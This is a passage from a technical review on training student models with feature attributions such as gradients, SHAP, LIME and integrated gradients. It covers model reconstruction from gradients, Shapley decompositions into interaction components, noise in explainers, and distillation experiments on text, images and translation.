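Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, worked out how many gradients it takes to learn one type of teacher completely. The teacher is a two-layer ReLU network with d inputs and h hidden units:

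f(x) = Σ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

Here Aᵢ is the vector of input weights for unit i, and wᵢ is its output weight. The student chooses inputs and receives the teacher's output and gradient at each. The proof assumes that each vector Aᵢ has length 1, that no two lie along the same line, and that none is a linear combination of the others. The first two assumptions do not restrict which functions the theorem covers, but the third means there can be no more hidden units than input dimensions.

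Under these assumptions, the student finds a function identical to the teacher with probability 1 − δ after O(h·log(h/δ)) queries, where O means "up to a constant factor". This bound does not depend on the number of inputs, d. With outputs alone, the student needs at least on the order of d·h queries. For 1,000 inputs and 50 hidden units, d·h is 50,000, while h·log h is about 200.

With this method, the student learns from changes in the gradient between samples, the same variation that Chowdhury and colleagues object to. Each hidden unit is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. Between boundaries, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. The student searches along a random line for two nearby points with different gradients. If only unit i's boundary lies between them, the difference is wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ, which gives that unit's weights except for their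 sign. After h such searches, 2h outputs are enough to work out the signs.

Distillation is harder than this, because the student usually gets a fixed set of samples and does not know the form of the teacher. Milli and colleagues also tried fitting networks to gradients on handwritten digits and small photographs, which took far fewer queries than fitting to labels, even when they did not know the teacher's architecture. They also showed that a student can replace each gradient with roughly d outputs at nearby points. As with the linear teacher, one attribution gives the student information that would otherwise take many runs of the teacher to get.

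### Why the results do not carry over to SHAP

For a linear teacher, each feature's SHAP value is the gradient for that feature multiplied by (xᵢ − average of xᵢ). No such rule holds in general. At (1, 1, 1), the toy teacher's gradient is (1, 2, 2) and its SHAP values are (1, 1, 1). Bordt and von Luxburg call Shapley explanations "unrelated to the gradient" because they depend on the sample's coordinates and not on how the model behaves near the sample.

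With a single feature, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction, so it contains no information about the slope. Sobolev training's advantage disappears in this case, because two values and two slopes determine a cubic but two predictions with their SHAP values do not.

With more features, a sample's SHAP values can contain up to d − 1 numbers that do not follow from the prediction and the average prediction. These numbers could greatly reduce how many samples a student needs, as they did with the linear teacher. But the proof by Milli and colleagues depends on gradients staying constant between boundaries and changing by a unit's weights at each one. SHAP values do neither, so a similar result for SHAP would need a different proof.

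LIME can come closer to a gradient. In the worked example at (1, 1, 1), its coefficient for feature 2 approached the derivative there, which is 2, when only the nearest inputs counted. But in ordinary use, LIME removes whole words or greys out patches of an image, which are much larger changes than a derivative describes.

The student's explanation must also be of the same kind as the teacher's. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if the derivative targets are not the teacher's own derivatives, no student with continuous derivatives can match both the teacher's outputs and those targets arbitrarily closely everywhere. For example, a student's gradients generally could not match the teacher's SHAP values everywhere while its outputs matched the teacher's. Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that a network can fit any outputs and any derivative targets on a finite set of samples, so the training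 loss could be low even with the wrong kind of target.

### Students smaller than their teachers

A student smaller than its teacher may have to trade accuracy on the outputs for accuracy on the attributions. Suppose the teacher is x³ for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the student can only be a straight line a·x, and the attributions are the slopes. The outputs match best at a = 0.6 and the slopes at a = 1. If both errors count equally, the student ends up at a = 0.9, where its squared error on the outputs is more than twice what it would be at 0.6. More data would not help, because the student is too simple.

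Srinivas and Fleuret found a pattern that fits this explanation. They distilled a nine-layer network into a four-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with and without gradient matching:

| Training images per class | Accuracy without gradients | Accuracy with gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.13% | 13.78% |
| 5 | 26.97% | 33.39% |
| 50 | 46.47% | 49.49% |
| 100 | 50.92% | 52.43% |
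| 500 | 56.65% | 54.57% |

Training on gradients helped the student most at five images per class and hurt it with the full dataset of 500 images per class. The gains with little data are evidence against the worry that gradients vary too much for a student to learn. The student having too little capacity could explain the harm with the full dataset, but Srinivas and Fleuret did not test this, and they give no margins of error for their figures.

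The available theory mostly concerns large students. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) proves that gradient-based training can make a two-layer network fit any outputs and directional derivatives at the training inputs, if the inputs are far enough apart and the network has more parameters than it needs. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020) shows that for some targets, a network can keep getting closer in both values and derivatives only if its parameters keep growing. Training can also fail for other reasons. When Srinivas and Fleuret moved to deeper networks, matching gradients of the final outputs made no progress, and they had to match derivatives of intermediate layers instead.

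Training on SHAP targets can also make a network's predictions less accurate. When Sena and Azevedo raised the weight of the Shapley loss from 1 to 50, the network's score for telling classes apart fell from 0.829 to 0.777, and its attributions became less accurate too.

### Explainers that still need their teacher

A network that has learned φ is not yet a student in the sense of distillation. FastSHAP's explainer outputs attributions, which have to be added to the average prediction to give a prediction. In the tabular experiments, this sum would not have been a fair test of whether the explainer had learned to predict. Jethani and colleagues corrected the explainer's outputs, both in training and in use, so that the sum equaled the teacher's actual prediction, and the explainer had to learn only how to divide that prediction among the features.

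Each explainer is also tied to the model it explains, since v(S) in its loss comes from that model. *TVE* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) describes training a separate explainer for every task as a major burden, and proposes one for image models that can be reused on new tasks without retraining. It learns how patches of an image affect the internal representation that a pretrained network computes, then passes the result through the new task's classifier, so it still uses part of the model being explained.

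Fonseca and Stoyanovich tried to estimate SHAP values without access to the model being explained. They trained a network on synthetic datasets for which they had calculated SHAP values, then gave it only the inputs and predictions from a new dataset. With random forests as teachers, the correlation between its estimates and the true SHAP values ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 across the 11 datasets. This method cannot be reliable in general, because teachers with the same predictions on every sample may still have different SHAP values, as the two teachers with identical features did. The network can only estimate which attributions are most likely, given the datasets and models used to train it.

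## When one feature value receives different attributions

For the toy teacher f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, feature 2 has a SHAP value of +1 in one sample and −1 in another, although the feature equals 1 in both. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude from such cases that a student has no function to learn. We can use a formula from Bordt and von Luxburg to see where the two values come from, and so work out which students have no function to learn.

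### Splitting a model into component functions

Any function of d features is a sum of component functions. There is a constant, one function for each feature, one for each pair of features, one for each group of three, and so on up to a single function of all d features:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁…d(x)

The split is not unique. For example, x2·x3 equals (x2 − 1)·(x3 − 1) + x2 + x3 − 1, which has single-feature terms that the shorter form lacks. Bordt and von Luxburg show that each way of filling in absent features corresponds to exactly one split. With v(S) as in the SHAP formula, the components are

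f₀ = v(none)

fᵢ = v(i) − v(none)

fᵢⱼ = v(i, j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(none)

and so on, with alternating signs, for larger groups. Each component is what a group of features adds beyond the contributions of all the smaller groups inside it. For the toy teacher, f₁ is x1, f₂₃ is 2·x2·x3, and every other component is zero.

Bordt and von Luxburg then prove that the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ · (sum of the pair components that contain i) + ⅓ · (sum of the three-way components that contain i) + … + (1/d) · f₁…d

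The fractions come from the random order in which SHAP adds the features. A pair component changes v only when the later of its two features is added, and that feature gets the whole effect. Each feature is the later one in half of all orders, so on average each gets half. In a group of three, each feature is the last of the three in a third of the orders, so each gets a third.

Feature 2 of the toy teacher has no component of its own, so its SHAP value is half of the pair component 2·x2·x3, or x2·x3. The earlier teacher that outputs 1 if at least one of its two features is 1 has both kinds of component. When feature 1 equals 1, its own component is 0.25, and the pair component is +0.25 if feature 2 is 0 and −0.25 if feature 2 is 1. Adding half of the pair component to feature 1's own component gives a SHAP value of 0.375 in the first case and 0.125 in the second.

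The same thing happens in trained models. Bordt and von Luxburg used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples, to predict from ten features whether a person earns more than $50,000. When plotted against age, the SHAP values for age scattered around a curve. Bordt and von Luxburg then gave interactions their own attributions, starting with pairs, then groups of up to four features, then groups of up to ten. Once all the interactions were separated out, the attribution of age depended only on age.

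### Teachers without interactions

If a teacher is additive, its pair components and all larger ones are zero, and the formula reduces to φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ). This is the recovery theorem of Bordt and von Luxburg. Interventional SHAP returns an additive model's component functions, each shifted so that it averages to zero over the background data. The functions can have any shape, and the features can depend on each other in any way. To check this, Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model on Californian census data and ran the standard Kernel SHAP software on it. For the feature they plotted, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

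The theorem also covers models whose interactions involve at most n features, as long as the explanation includes attributions for all groups of up to n features. Those attributions then return the components. For the toy teacher, attributions for single features and pairs would be enough.

The converse holds because SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. If each SHAP value depended only on its own feature, the prediction would be a constant plus a sum of one-feature functions, which is an additive model. So with interventional SHAP, each feature value gets a single attribution exactly when the teacher is additive, meaning it has no interactions between features.

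Observational SHAP needs the features to be independent as well. Bordt and von Luxburg show why with the additive teacher f = x1 + x2, whose two features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Knowing x1 now gives a best guess for x2, namely ρ·x1, and the observational SHAP value of feature 1 becomes

φ₁ = (1 + ρ/2)·x1 − (ρ/2)·x2

With a correlation of 0.8, feature 1 receives an attribution of 1.0 at (1, 1) and 1.8 at (1, −1), although the teacher has no interaction. Interventional SHAP gives it 1 at both points.

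A student with one part per feature could copy such a teacher perfectly, but not if it trains only on the observational SHAP values with squared error. For a given x1, the other feature averages 0.8·x1, so the part for feature 1 learns 1.4·x1 − 0.4·0.8·x1 = 1.08·x1. The part for feature 2 likewise learns 1.08·x2, so the student's predictions are 8% too large. This is another reason to use the interventional version in an explanation term.

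### Which students have a function to learn

If the features are independent and the background data follow the same distribution as the training samples, every interaction component averages to zero over any one of its features, whatever values the others take. A student part that receives only xᵢ and trains with squared error therefore learns fᵢ and nothing about the interactions, just as the part for feature 2 of the toy teacher learns 0.

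Together, the parts then predict f₀ plus the sum of the fᵢ. When the features are independent, this sum is also the additive function closest to the teacher in squared error. So, given enough data, any student with one part per feature learns the same function whether it trains on SHAP values or on predictions, as it does with the toy teacher.

The formula carries over to groups. If each group counts as one player, the groups that an interaction touches share it equally, and an interaction inside a single group stays whole. Sivill and Flach prove the case in which no interaction crosses from one group to another: each group's Shapley value is then the group's own function. For the toy teacher, the possible parts do as follows:

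| The part receives | Its SHAP target | Best guess from its input | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| feature 1 | x1 | x1 | 0 |
| feature 2 | x2·x3 | 0 | 1 |
| features 1 and 2 | x1 + x2·x3 | x1 | 1 |
| features 2 and 3 | 2·x2·x3 | 2·x2·x3 | 0 |

Of the two groupings, only the one that keeps features 2 and 3 together works.

A good grouping does not always exist. Take a teacher with twenty features that multiplies each one by the next and adds up the results:

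f = x1·x2 + x2·x3 + … + x19·x20

No feature interacts with more than two others, but dividing the features into disjoint groups always splits at least one product between groups. The only disjoint grouping that keeps every product intact puts all twenty features together, which is an ordinary black box. If groups could overlap, a part that received features 4, 5 and 6 could exactly reproduce the SHAP value of feature 5, which is ½·(x4·x5 + x5·x6), but Chowdhury and colleagues define superfeatures as disjoint groups.

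In general, a part can reproduce a feature's SHAP value if it receives that feature and every feature that interacts with it. A student that receives the whole input always meets this condition. A part that receives a single feature meets it only if the teacher uses that feature additively, as the toy teacher does with feature 1. The claim that the target function is "simply undefined" is therefore false for a whole-input student but correct for parts that are missing an interacting feature, including the parts of a badly grouped student.

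### What a single attribution hides

A whole-input student has a function to learn, but each attribution may give it little information. The formula adds a feature's own component and its shares of all its interactions into one number, so different teachers can produce the same number.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give an extreme case. If a teacher multiplies d independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an attribution of f(x)/d, whatever its own value. For the input (10, 1, 1), the output is 10 and each feature gets 10/3, although the first is ten times as large as the others.

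A feature can also get an attribution of zero even though it takes part in several interactions. The function x1·x2 − x1·x3 gives feature 1 a SHAP value of ½·x1·x2 − ½·x1·x3, which is 0 at (1, 1, 1), where the two terms cancel, and 1 at (1, 1, −1). A feature's own component can cancel its interactions too. For x1 − 2·x1·x2, feature 1 gets 0 at (1, 1), but it still matters there, because changing it to −1 moves the output from −1 to +1.

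Bordt and von Luxburg list estimates that show cancellation for another nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from ten features whether a person commutes for more than 20 minutes. For one person, a feature with an own component of −0.110 had nine pair components between −0.055 and +0.068. The absolute values of these pair components add up to 0.18, but the components themselves add up to only 0.02, so they changed the feature's SHAP value by 0.01.

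Comparing SHAP values across samples can reveal an interaction that one sample's values don't show. The toy teacher and x1 + x2 + x3 have the same SHAP values at (1, 1, 1), but at (1, 1, −1) the attribution of feature 2 is −1 for the toy teacher and still 1 for the sum. A student that receives the whole input can use this change to detect that feature 2 interacts with feature 3. The variation that Chowdhury and colleagues object to is therefore the only sign of an interaction in the SHAP values.

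### How much interaction classifiers contain

The one-to-many problem would hardly matter if good models were nearly additive. Bordt and von Luxburg measured this with the average number of features per component, in which larger components count for more:

degree of interaction = average of Σ |S|·|f_S(x)| / average of Σ |f_S(x)|

Here f_S is the component for the group S, |S| is the number of features in S, and the averages are over the data. If we ignore the constant, an additive model scores 1. The toy teacher scores (1·1 + 2·2) / (1 + 2), or about 1.67.

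The experiments compared an additive model, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier on four datasets: two census tasks, a credit-risk task and the classic Iris flower data. The additive model did fairly well on all four, though on the more complex datasets at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The degree of interaction varied widely between classifiers and did not correspond to accuracy. For example, the nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the additive model.

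In distillation, a student with one part per feature would therefore get conflicting targets from most of these teachers, but on data like these it might lose little accuracy by ignoring the interactions. A model with a high degree of interaction can still be easy to explain by other means. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that one can explain a nearest-neighbour prediction by showing the training examples behind it. They could estimate the components reliably only with few features, and their datasets had at most ten, so the results may not extend to images or text, where a single pixel or word rarely means much on its own.

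### Random noise and systematic variation

Interactions are not the only reason why attributions change, since those from LIME and Kernel SHAP also contain random noise. With squared error and noise that averages to zero, the smallest error that a student can reach is

variance of the noise + variance of the true attribution among samples that look the same to the student

Running the explainer m times and averaging the results divides the first variance by m but doesn't change the second. The second is zero for a whole-input student, because different samples always give it different inputs. Both students average their targets, but a part that receives only x2 averages targets whose true values differ. For feature 2 of the toy teacher, that part misses the true value by 1 in every sample, even if the noise disappears.

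Recent measurements show that the noise is often large enough to change a reader's conclusion. In *ITL-LIME*, Raza, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran LIME five times on each of 40 samples from small health and student-survey datasets. They compared the top three features from different runs, dividing the number of features two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two three-feature lists with two features in common score 0.5. LIME averaged between 0.79 and 0.92, depending on the dataset and model. Two variants that fit the surrogate to real data points instead of random perturbations scored 1.00, the maximum. On images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.889 over ten LIME runs for each of 100 pictures, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between the rankings) to 1 (complete agreement).

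Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the sample fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a different random draw of 100 background cases. They used a neural network for tabular data and Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. The most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. Choosing the background cases more carefully lowered this to 32.0%. On two datasets with fewer than 1,000 records each, the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96–97% of runs.

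These figures look worse for a person than for a student model. Hwang and colleagues found that the attributions moved very little, and that the rankings changed because several features had nearly equal values. On Give Me Some Credit, for a model whose output runs from 0 to 1, the average straight-line distance between SHAP values computed with 100 random background cases and those computed with the full training data was only 0.006 to 0.010. A difference that small would barely affect a squared-error loss. It might affect a loss based on cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the attributions and so gives the same noise more weight where they are small.

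Stable attributions can still be the wrong targets. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background cases with cluster centres that summarize the data, the attributions hardly changed between runs, but they were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-data values as those from random draws. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-data ones by more than the chosen threshold in 89% of cases, compared with 6% for random draws. Interventional SHAP averages over background cases, so the errors from random draws cancel over many runs. The cluster centres shift the attributions in the same direction every time, so a student would learn that error.

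The choice of background is therefore part of what the student has to learn, rather than a source of noise. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues show that this choice can reverse an attribution's sign. In their example, the model's output for a sample is lower than at any nearby point but higher than the average over the population. SHAP gives a positive value when the background is the whole population and a negative one when it consists of similar cases.

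Changing the background can move the conflicts between attributions to other samples, but it can't remove them if the teacher has interactions. Suppose features 2 and 3 equal 1 in every background case for the toy teacher. Feature 2 then gets an attribution of 0 whenever it equals 1, so the two samples that gave +1 and −1 now agree. But when feature 2 equals −1, it gets −4 if feature 3 is 1 and 0 if feature 3 is −1.

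Attributions also depend on which features are included in the explanation. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature changes observational SHAP values, even if the model's predictions stay the same. For the teacher x1·x2 at (1, 1), with features that are independently +1 or −1, each feature gets ½. If the explanation also includes a copy of feature 2, feature 1 gets ⅔, and feature 2 and its copy get ⅙ each. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) studies a related choice, whether a numerical feature such as age enters the model as a number or in bands. It measures the effect of this choice and each explainer's own noise on the same samples, so that the two can be told apart.

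Retraining the teacher produces a new model, whose attributions may differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studies rankings of features by their importance over a whole dataset. It proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. Rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of the 77 public datasets it surveyed. Hwang and colleagues found that on their smaller datasets, retraining usually changed SHAP values more than rerunning the explainer did, and on their larger ones, usually less. The teacher is normally fixed in distillation, so this instability does not make its attributions contradictory. But a student with the same predictions as the teacher may rely on a different one of two correlated features, and an explanation term is supposed to correct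 that kind of difference.

Different methods also disagree. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME rankings over a whole credit dataset. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, but the order of those eight agreed only weakly (rank correlation 0.43, which could be due to chance). LIME's most important feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh in SHAP. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods in which median rank correlations were below 0.5, and argue that such results are mostly expected because the methods calculate different quantities. Before calling it a real disagreement, they would check that both methods explain the same output using the same features, that they treat absent features the same way, and that neither has a large approximation error. A student can learn from either LIME or SHAP if all its targets come from the same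 method with the same settings.

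## What experiments with per-sample attributions found

A student that receives the whole input has a definite function to learn, but the teacher's attributions may vary too much to learn from a realistic number of samples (the statistical reading), or they may add no information beyond the teacher's predictions (the informational reading). Several groups have tested these possibilities by training students on attributions. Their students all receive the whole input, so the results don't apply to students that have a separate part for each feature.

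### Highlights in training but not at test

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) measures the value of an explanation by how much it raises a student's simulation accuracy. One student trains on texts and the teacher's answers, and another trains on the same data plus explanations. Both then predict the teacher's answers on new texts, without explanations.

Pruthi and colleagues withhold the explanations at test time because an explanation can reveal the teacher's answer. Suppose a method highlights the first word of every review that the teacher classifies as negative and the second word of every review that it classifies as positive. A student that could see the highlights at test time would match the teacher perfectly without learning anything about how the teacher classifies reviews.

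Pruthi and colleagues used BERT-base, an early language model, as the teacher and trained it to tell positive from negative film reviews. It classified 93.5% of the test reviews correctly. They compared seven attribution methods, including LIME but not SHAP. For each review, they kept the 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest scores and discarded the scores, so that every method provided the same amount of information. The selected tokens differed greatly between methods. LIME shared only 11% to 16% of its tokens with any other single method, compared with the 10% expected from random selection.

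The students used the highlights in one of two ways. Attention regularization acts on the student's attention weights, which set how much each token counts when the network combines information from the whole text. It adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = error on the teacher's answers + λ · KL(h ‖ a)

Here h is spread evenly over the highlighted tokens, a is the student's attention weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Multitask learning instead trains the student to predict both the teacher's answer and which tokens the explanation highlights.

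Two of the methods did especially well. One simply uses the teacher's own attention weights as the explanation. The other, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline b that stands for missing information, such as all zeros:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from b to x)

For the toy teacher f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 and a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the integrated gradients are (1, 1, 1) at the input (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1) at the input (1, 1, −1). These equal the SHAP values, so integrated gradients are one-to-many in the same way.

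The table gives simulation accuracy in percent. A BiLSTM is an older type of network that reads a text in both directions. The first two students used attention regularization and the third used multitask learning.

| Source of the highlights | BERT-base, 1,000 reviews | BiLSTM with attention, 1,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 4,000 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No highlights | 91.5 | 78.2 | 71.1 |
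| Random tokens | 90.6 | 78.2 | 75.8 |
| Tokens that only encode the answer | 82.8 | 68.0 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 79.5 | 77.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Teacher's attention | 93.9 | 81.1 | 78.1 |

For the BERT-base student, LIME's highlights made almost no difference, while integrated gradients added 1.1 points and attention added 2.4. The order was the same for a larger BERT student. The plain BiLSTM also gained from the teacher's attention, even though it has no attention weights, so the penalty acting on attention weights is probably not the only reason attention did well.

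LIME's poor result is surprising because deleting the tokens it highlighted lowered the teacher's output by 0.32 on average, more than for any other method. The drop was 0.28 for attention and 0.17 for integrated gradients. Pruthi and colleagues point out that this test favours LIME, which fits its surrogate to texts with words removed. Still, the tokens whose deletion changed the teacher's output most were not the ones that helped a student most. Pruthi and colleagues also tried the experiment with crowdworkers and found no significant differences between explanations.

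### How much random highlights explain

In the last column of the table, LIME raised the BiLSTM's accuracy by 6.0 points, but random highlights raised it by 4.7, so most of LIME's gain did not depend on which tokens it highlighted. Highlights that only encoded the answer did slightly better than LIME. Pruthi and colleagues write that such trivial highlights do not beat training without explanations, which is true in most of their settings but not in this one.

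They don't explain why random highlights helped. A second task of any kind may have made a weak student's training more stable. Highlights that encode the answer may have helped because they repeat it once for each token the student has to mark. The effect was smaller with 8,000 reviews, where the BiLSTM scored 85.1% without highlights, 86.4% with random ones, 87.1% with LIME and 88.3% with attention.

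Random highlights gave no benefit under attention regularization. The BiLSTM with attention scored 78.2% with or without them, so its gains of 1.3 points from LIME highlights and 2.9 from attention highlights probably came from the content of those highlights. Explanation quality also mattered in another test, where Pruthi and colleagues randomly removed increasing shares of the highlights that people had marked in film reviews. The students' accuracy fell as the share removed grew, with a correlation of −0.72.

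Reducing each explanation to a list of tokens may have hidden some of its value, but for attention the loss was small. Students trained on the complete attention weights scored higher than students trained on the top 10% of tokens, by 0.9 points with 500 reviews and 0.1 points with 2,000.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested explanations on question answering, where the student finds the answer to a question in a passage. The teacher marked phrases in the question and the passage that refer to the same thing, and the student's loss rewarded attention between the matching phrases. They measured the overlap between the student's answers and the teacher's with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100. With 250 examples, the explanations raised this score by 7.9 points, from 25.0 to 32.9. The gain fell to 2.9 points with 4,000 examples and disappeared with 16,000.

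This fits the idea that explanations help most when data are scarce. But the question-answering teacher learned to produce its explanations from examples that people had written. Its markings are not post hoc attributions, so they provide little evidence about LIME or SHAP.

### Attributions in the distillation loss

The students of Pruthi and colleagues learned only from the teacher's chosen answers. In ordinary distillation, the student also sees the teacher's probabilities, which leaves less for an explanation to add. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AD-KD*, tested whether integrated gradients still help in that case. Their loss is

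loss = (1 − α) · CE + α · KL + β · ‖A_teacher − A_student‖

The first two parts are the usual ones for the true labels and the teacher's softened probabilities. In the third, A holds one score for each pair of token and class, and β is the weight of the explanation term.

To calculate these scores, Wu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Turn each token into its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network.
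2. Calculate integrated gradients for every number in the embedding, with a meaningless padding token as the baseline.
3. For the teacher, drop the dimensions with the lowest scores, which Wu and colleagues regard as noise.
4. Combine the remaining scores of each token into their length (the square root of the sum of squares), which removes the signs.
5. Scale the scores for each class so that only their relative size matters.

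To save computation, Wu and colleagues replaced the average along the line with a single gradient, taken at the input. For the toy teacher at (1, 1, 1), this gives (1, 2, 2), which adds up to 5, although the output differs from the baseline output by only 3. More steps would give a better approximation, but when they tried up to eight, the student's scores fluctuated without steadily improving. The student seems to have needed only a rough indication of which tokens mattered.

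Wu and colleagues distilled BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, into a version with 66 million. On the test sets of eight GLUE tasks, the smaller model averaged 77.9 without a teacher, 78.6 with plain distillation and 79.6 with attributions. The teacher scored 81.4. More than half of the gain over plain distillation came from one task, CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. The average gain was larger on the development sets, at 1.8 points, but the test scores are the safer comparison because the attribution method has two more settings to tune.

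The student did not gain on every task. On SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences, it scored 91.8 with attributions and 92.0 without. Wu and colleagues suggest that when sentences are this short, the student can already learn from the teacher's probabilities which words matter. If so, the informational reading holds for that task. Their main experiments lack a control with random maps, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the content of the attributions.

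Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a clearer pattern on images. For ordinary networks, they matched Grad-CAM heat maps. For B-cos networks, whose calculation for each image can be written as a set of weights on the input, they matched those weights. The weights change from image to image, so they are also per-sample explanations.

The teacher was a 34-layer network and the student an 18-layer one. Both classified ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Each cell shows the result of plain distillation and then the result with explanation matching.

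| Networks | Training images per class | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with the teacher (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 50 | 49.8 → 54.9 | 55.5 → 61.7 |
| Ordinary | 200 | 63.1 → 64.1 | 71.9 → 73.2 |
| Ordinary | all | 71.8 → 71.8 | 81.2 → 81.6 |
| B-cos | 50 | 35.3 → 43.9 | 38.4 → 48.4 |
| B-cos | 200 | 56.5 → 58.8 | 62.9 → 66.0 |
| B-cos | all | 70.3 → 70.6 | 79.9 → 80.3 |

With 50 images per class, about 4% of the dataset, explanations raised accuracy by 5.1 and 8.6 points, but they barely raised it with all the data. They also helped when a student learned an ImageNet classifier from pictures of scenes instead of ImageNet images. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 19.8% with explanations and 14.9% without.

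Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also found that approximate explanations can be useful. They calculated each explanation map once, then cropped and flipped it together with its image instead of running the teacher again. With 50 images per class and a different B-cos teacher, a student trained this way reached 38.7%, compared with 33.4% for a student that reused the teacher's outputs in the same way and 37.3% for plain distillation with fresh outputs for every crop.

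These studies used small models by current standards. More recently, Hernandez, Chang and Nordling (2025), in *Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients*, tried to pass on the teacher's attributions by changing the student's training images instead of adding an explanation term to its loss. They calculated the teacher's integrated gradients for every image before training. During training, they replaced a random one in ten images with an equal mixture of the image and its attribution map. This brightened the pixels that influenced the teacher's prediction.

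They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a student about a quarter of the teacher's size. Over ten training runs, average accuracy was 91.18% without a teacher, 91.62% with distillation, and 92.02% with distillation and maps. Over 60 runs that each used a random 80% of the training data, the averages were 90.05%, 90.65% and 91.29%. The maps added 0.4 to 0.6 points to plain distillation. The 1.1-point improvement in the paper's abstract is larger because it compares the best run with maps to the best run without a teacher.

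With 60 runs, a difference of 0.6 points is too large to attribute to chance, but its cause is uncertain because Hernandez and colleagues do not compare the maps with random overlays. Altering a tenth of the training images might help a student regardless of what the overlay shows, just as random highlights helped the BiLSTM. Without distillation, the maps made no significant difference.

### When predictions leave the teacher's reasons open

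Attributions should be most useful when a student cannot tell from the training data which features the teacher relies on, as in the earlier example with two identical features. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested a realistic case with Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds. In the training pictures, water birds always appear on water and land birds on land, so a student can answer correctly by looking only at the background.

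Parchami-Araghi and colleagues distilled a teacher model, which had received extra training to base its predictions on the bird, into four types of student. They tested the students on pictures of water birds over land and land birds over water. With plain distillation, the students classified only 20.5% to 27.5% of these pictures correctly, so they had mostly learned to use the background. Training the students to match the teacher's Grad-CAM maps raised their accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.8%, and their agreement with the teacher from 55.5–59.0% to 64.4–68.7%.

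The maps therefore contained information that the students had not learned from the teacher's predictions on the training pictures. But the maps only partly solved the problem, because the students with maps still did worse than guessing, which would be right half of the time with two classes.

A fair test of the informational reading would give the comparison student extra predictions instead of maps, and one setting in this experiment comes close. It uses mixup, which blends pairs of training images, so the student also trains on the teacher's predictions for the blends. Mixup and longer training both brought the distilled students closer to the teacher, but matching explanations still helped in every setting. However, blends are not the most informative inputs for this purpose. The teacher's predictions on images with the bird cut out or the background replaced might have taught the student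 as much as the maps did.

### Maps that students also see at test

By far the largest reported gains come from machine translation, but they are hard to interpret. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, compared eight attribution methods by giving their maps to a student. Each map is a table with one row per source token and one column per translation token, and each cell shows how much the source token contributed to the translation token.

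The student adds the map to its attention scores, multiplies or averages the two, or replaces its scores with the map. Multiplying worked best. The students trained from scratch to translate German, French or Arabic into English, using 220,000 sentence pairs for each language pair.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured the results with BLEU, which scores the overlap in word sequences between two translations from 0 to 100. When the student had to reproduce the teacher's translations, the best maps had these effects:

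| Source language | BLEU without a map | BLEU with the best map | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 54.55 | 75.4 | 20.9 |
| French | 53.38 | 83.0 | 29.6 |
| Arabic | 59.45 | 82.8 | 23.3 |

The students received maps at test as well as in training, and each test map came from the translation that the student had to reproduce. Such a map can leak the answer. For example, the German sentence "Ich habe den Hund gesehen" could become "I saw the dog" or "I have seen the dog". If each word is one token, the map for the first translation has four columns and the map for the second has five. The columns also show the word order, since those for "I saw the dog" would point mainly to "Ich", "gesehen", "den" and "Hund", in that order. A student could get the length and rough word order of the teacher's translation from this map, even if it had learned nothing about how the teacher translates.

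A separate experiment, which calculated the maps from a person's translation instead of the teacher's, also suggests a leak. The best map from a larger French–English teacher raised the student's overlap with the person's translation from 27.1 to 63.0. A French sentence usually has several correct translations and does not show which one the person chose, but a map calculated from that choice contains clues to it.

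Nourbakhsh and colleagues call the design an oracle setting, describe the maps as a kind of memory from which the student can reconstruct the translation, and use the BLEU scores only to rank attribution methods. The gains are therefore not comparable with those of Pruthi and colleagues, whose students had no explanations at test time.

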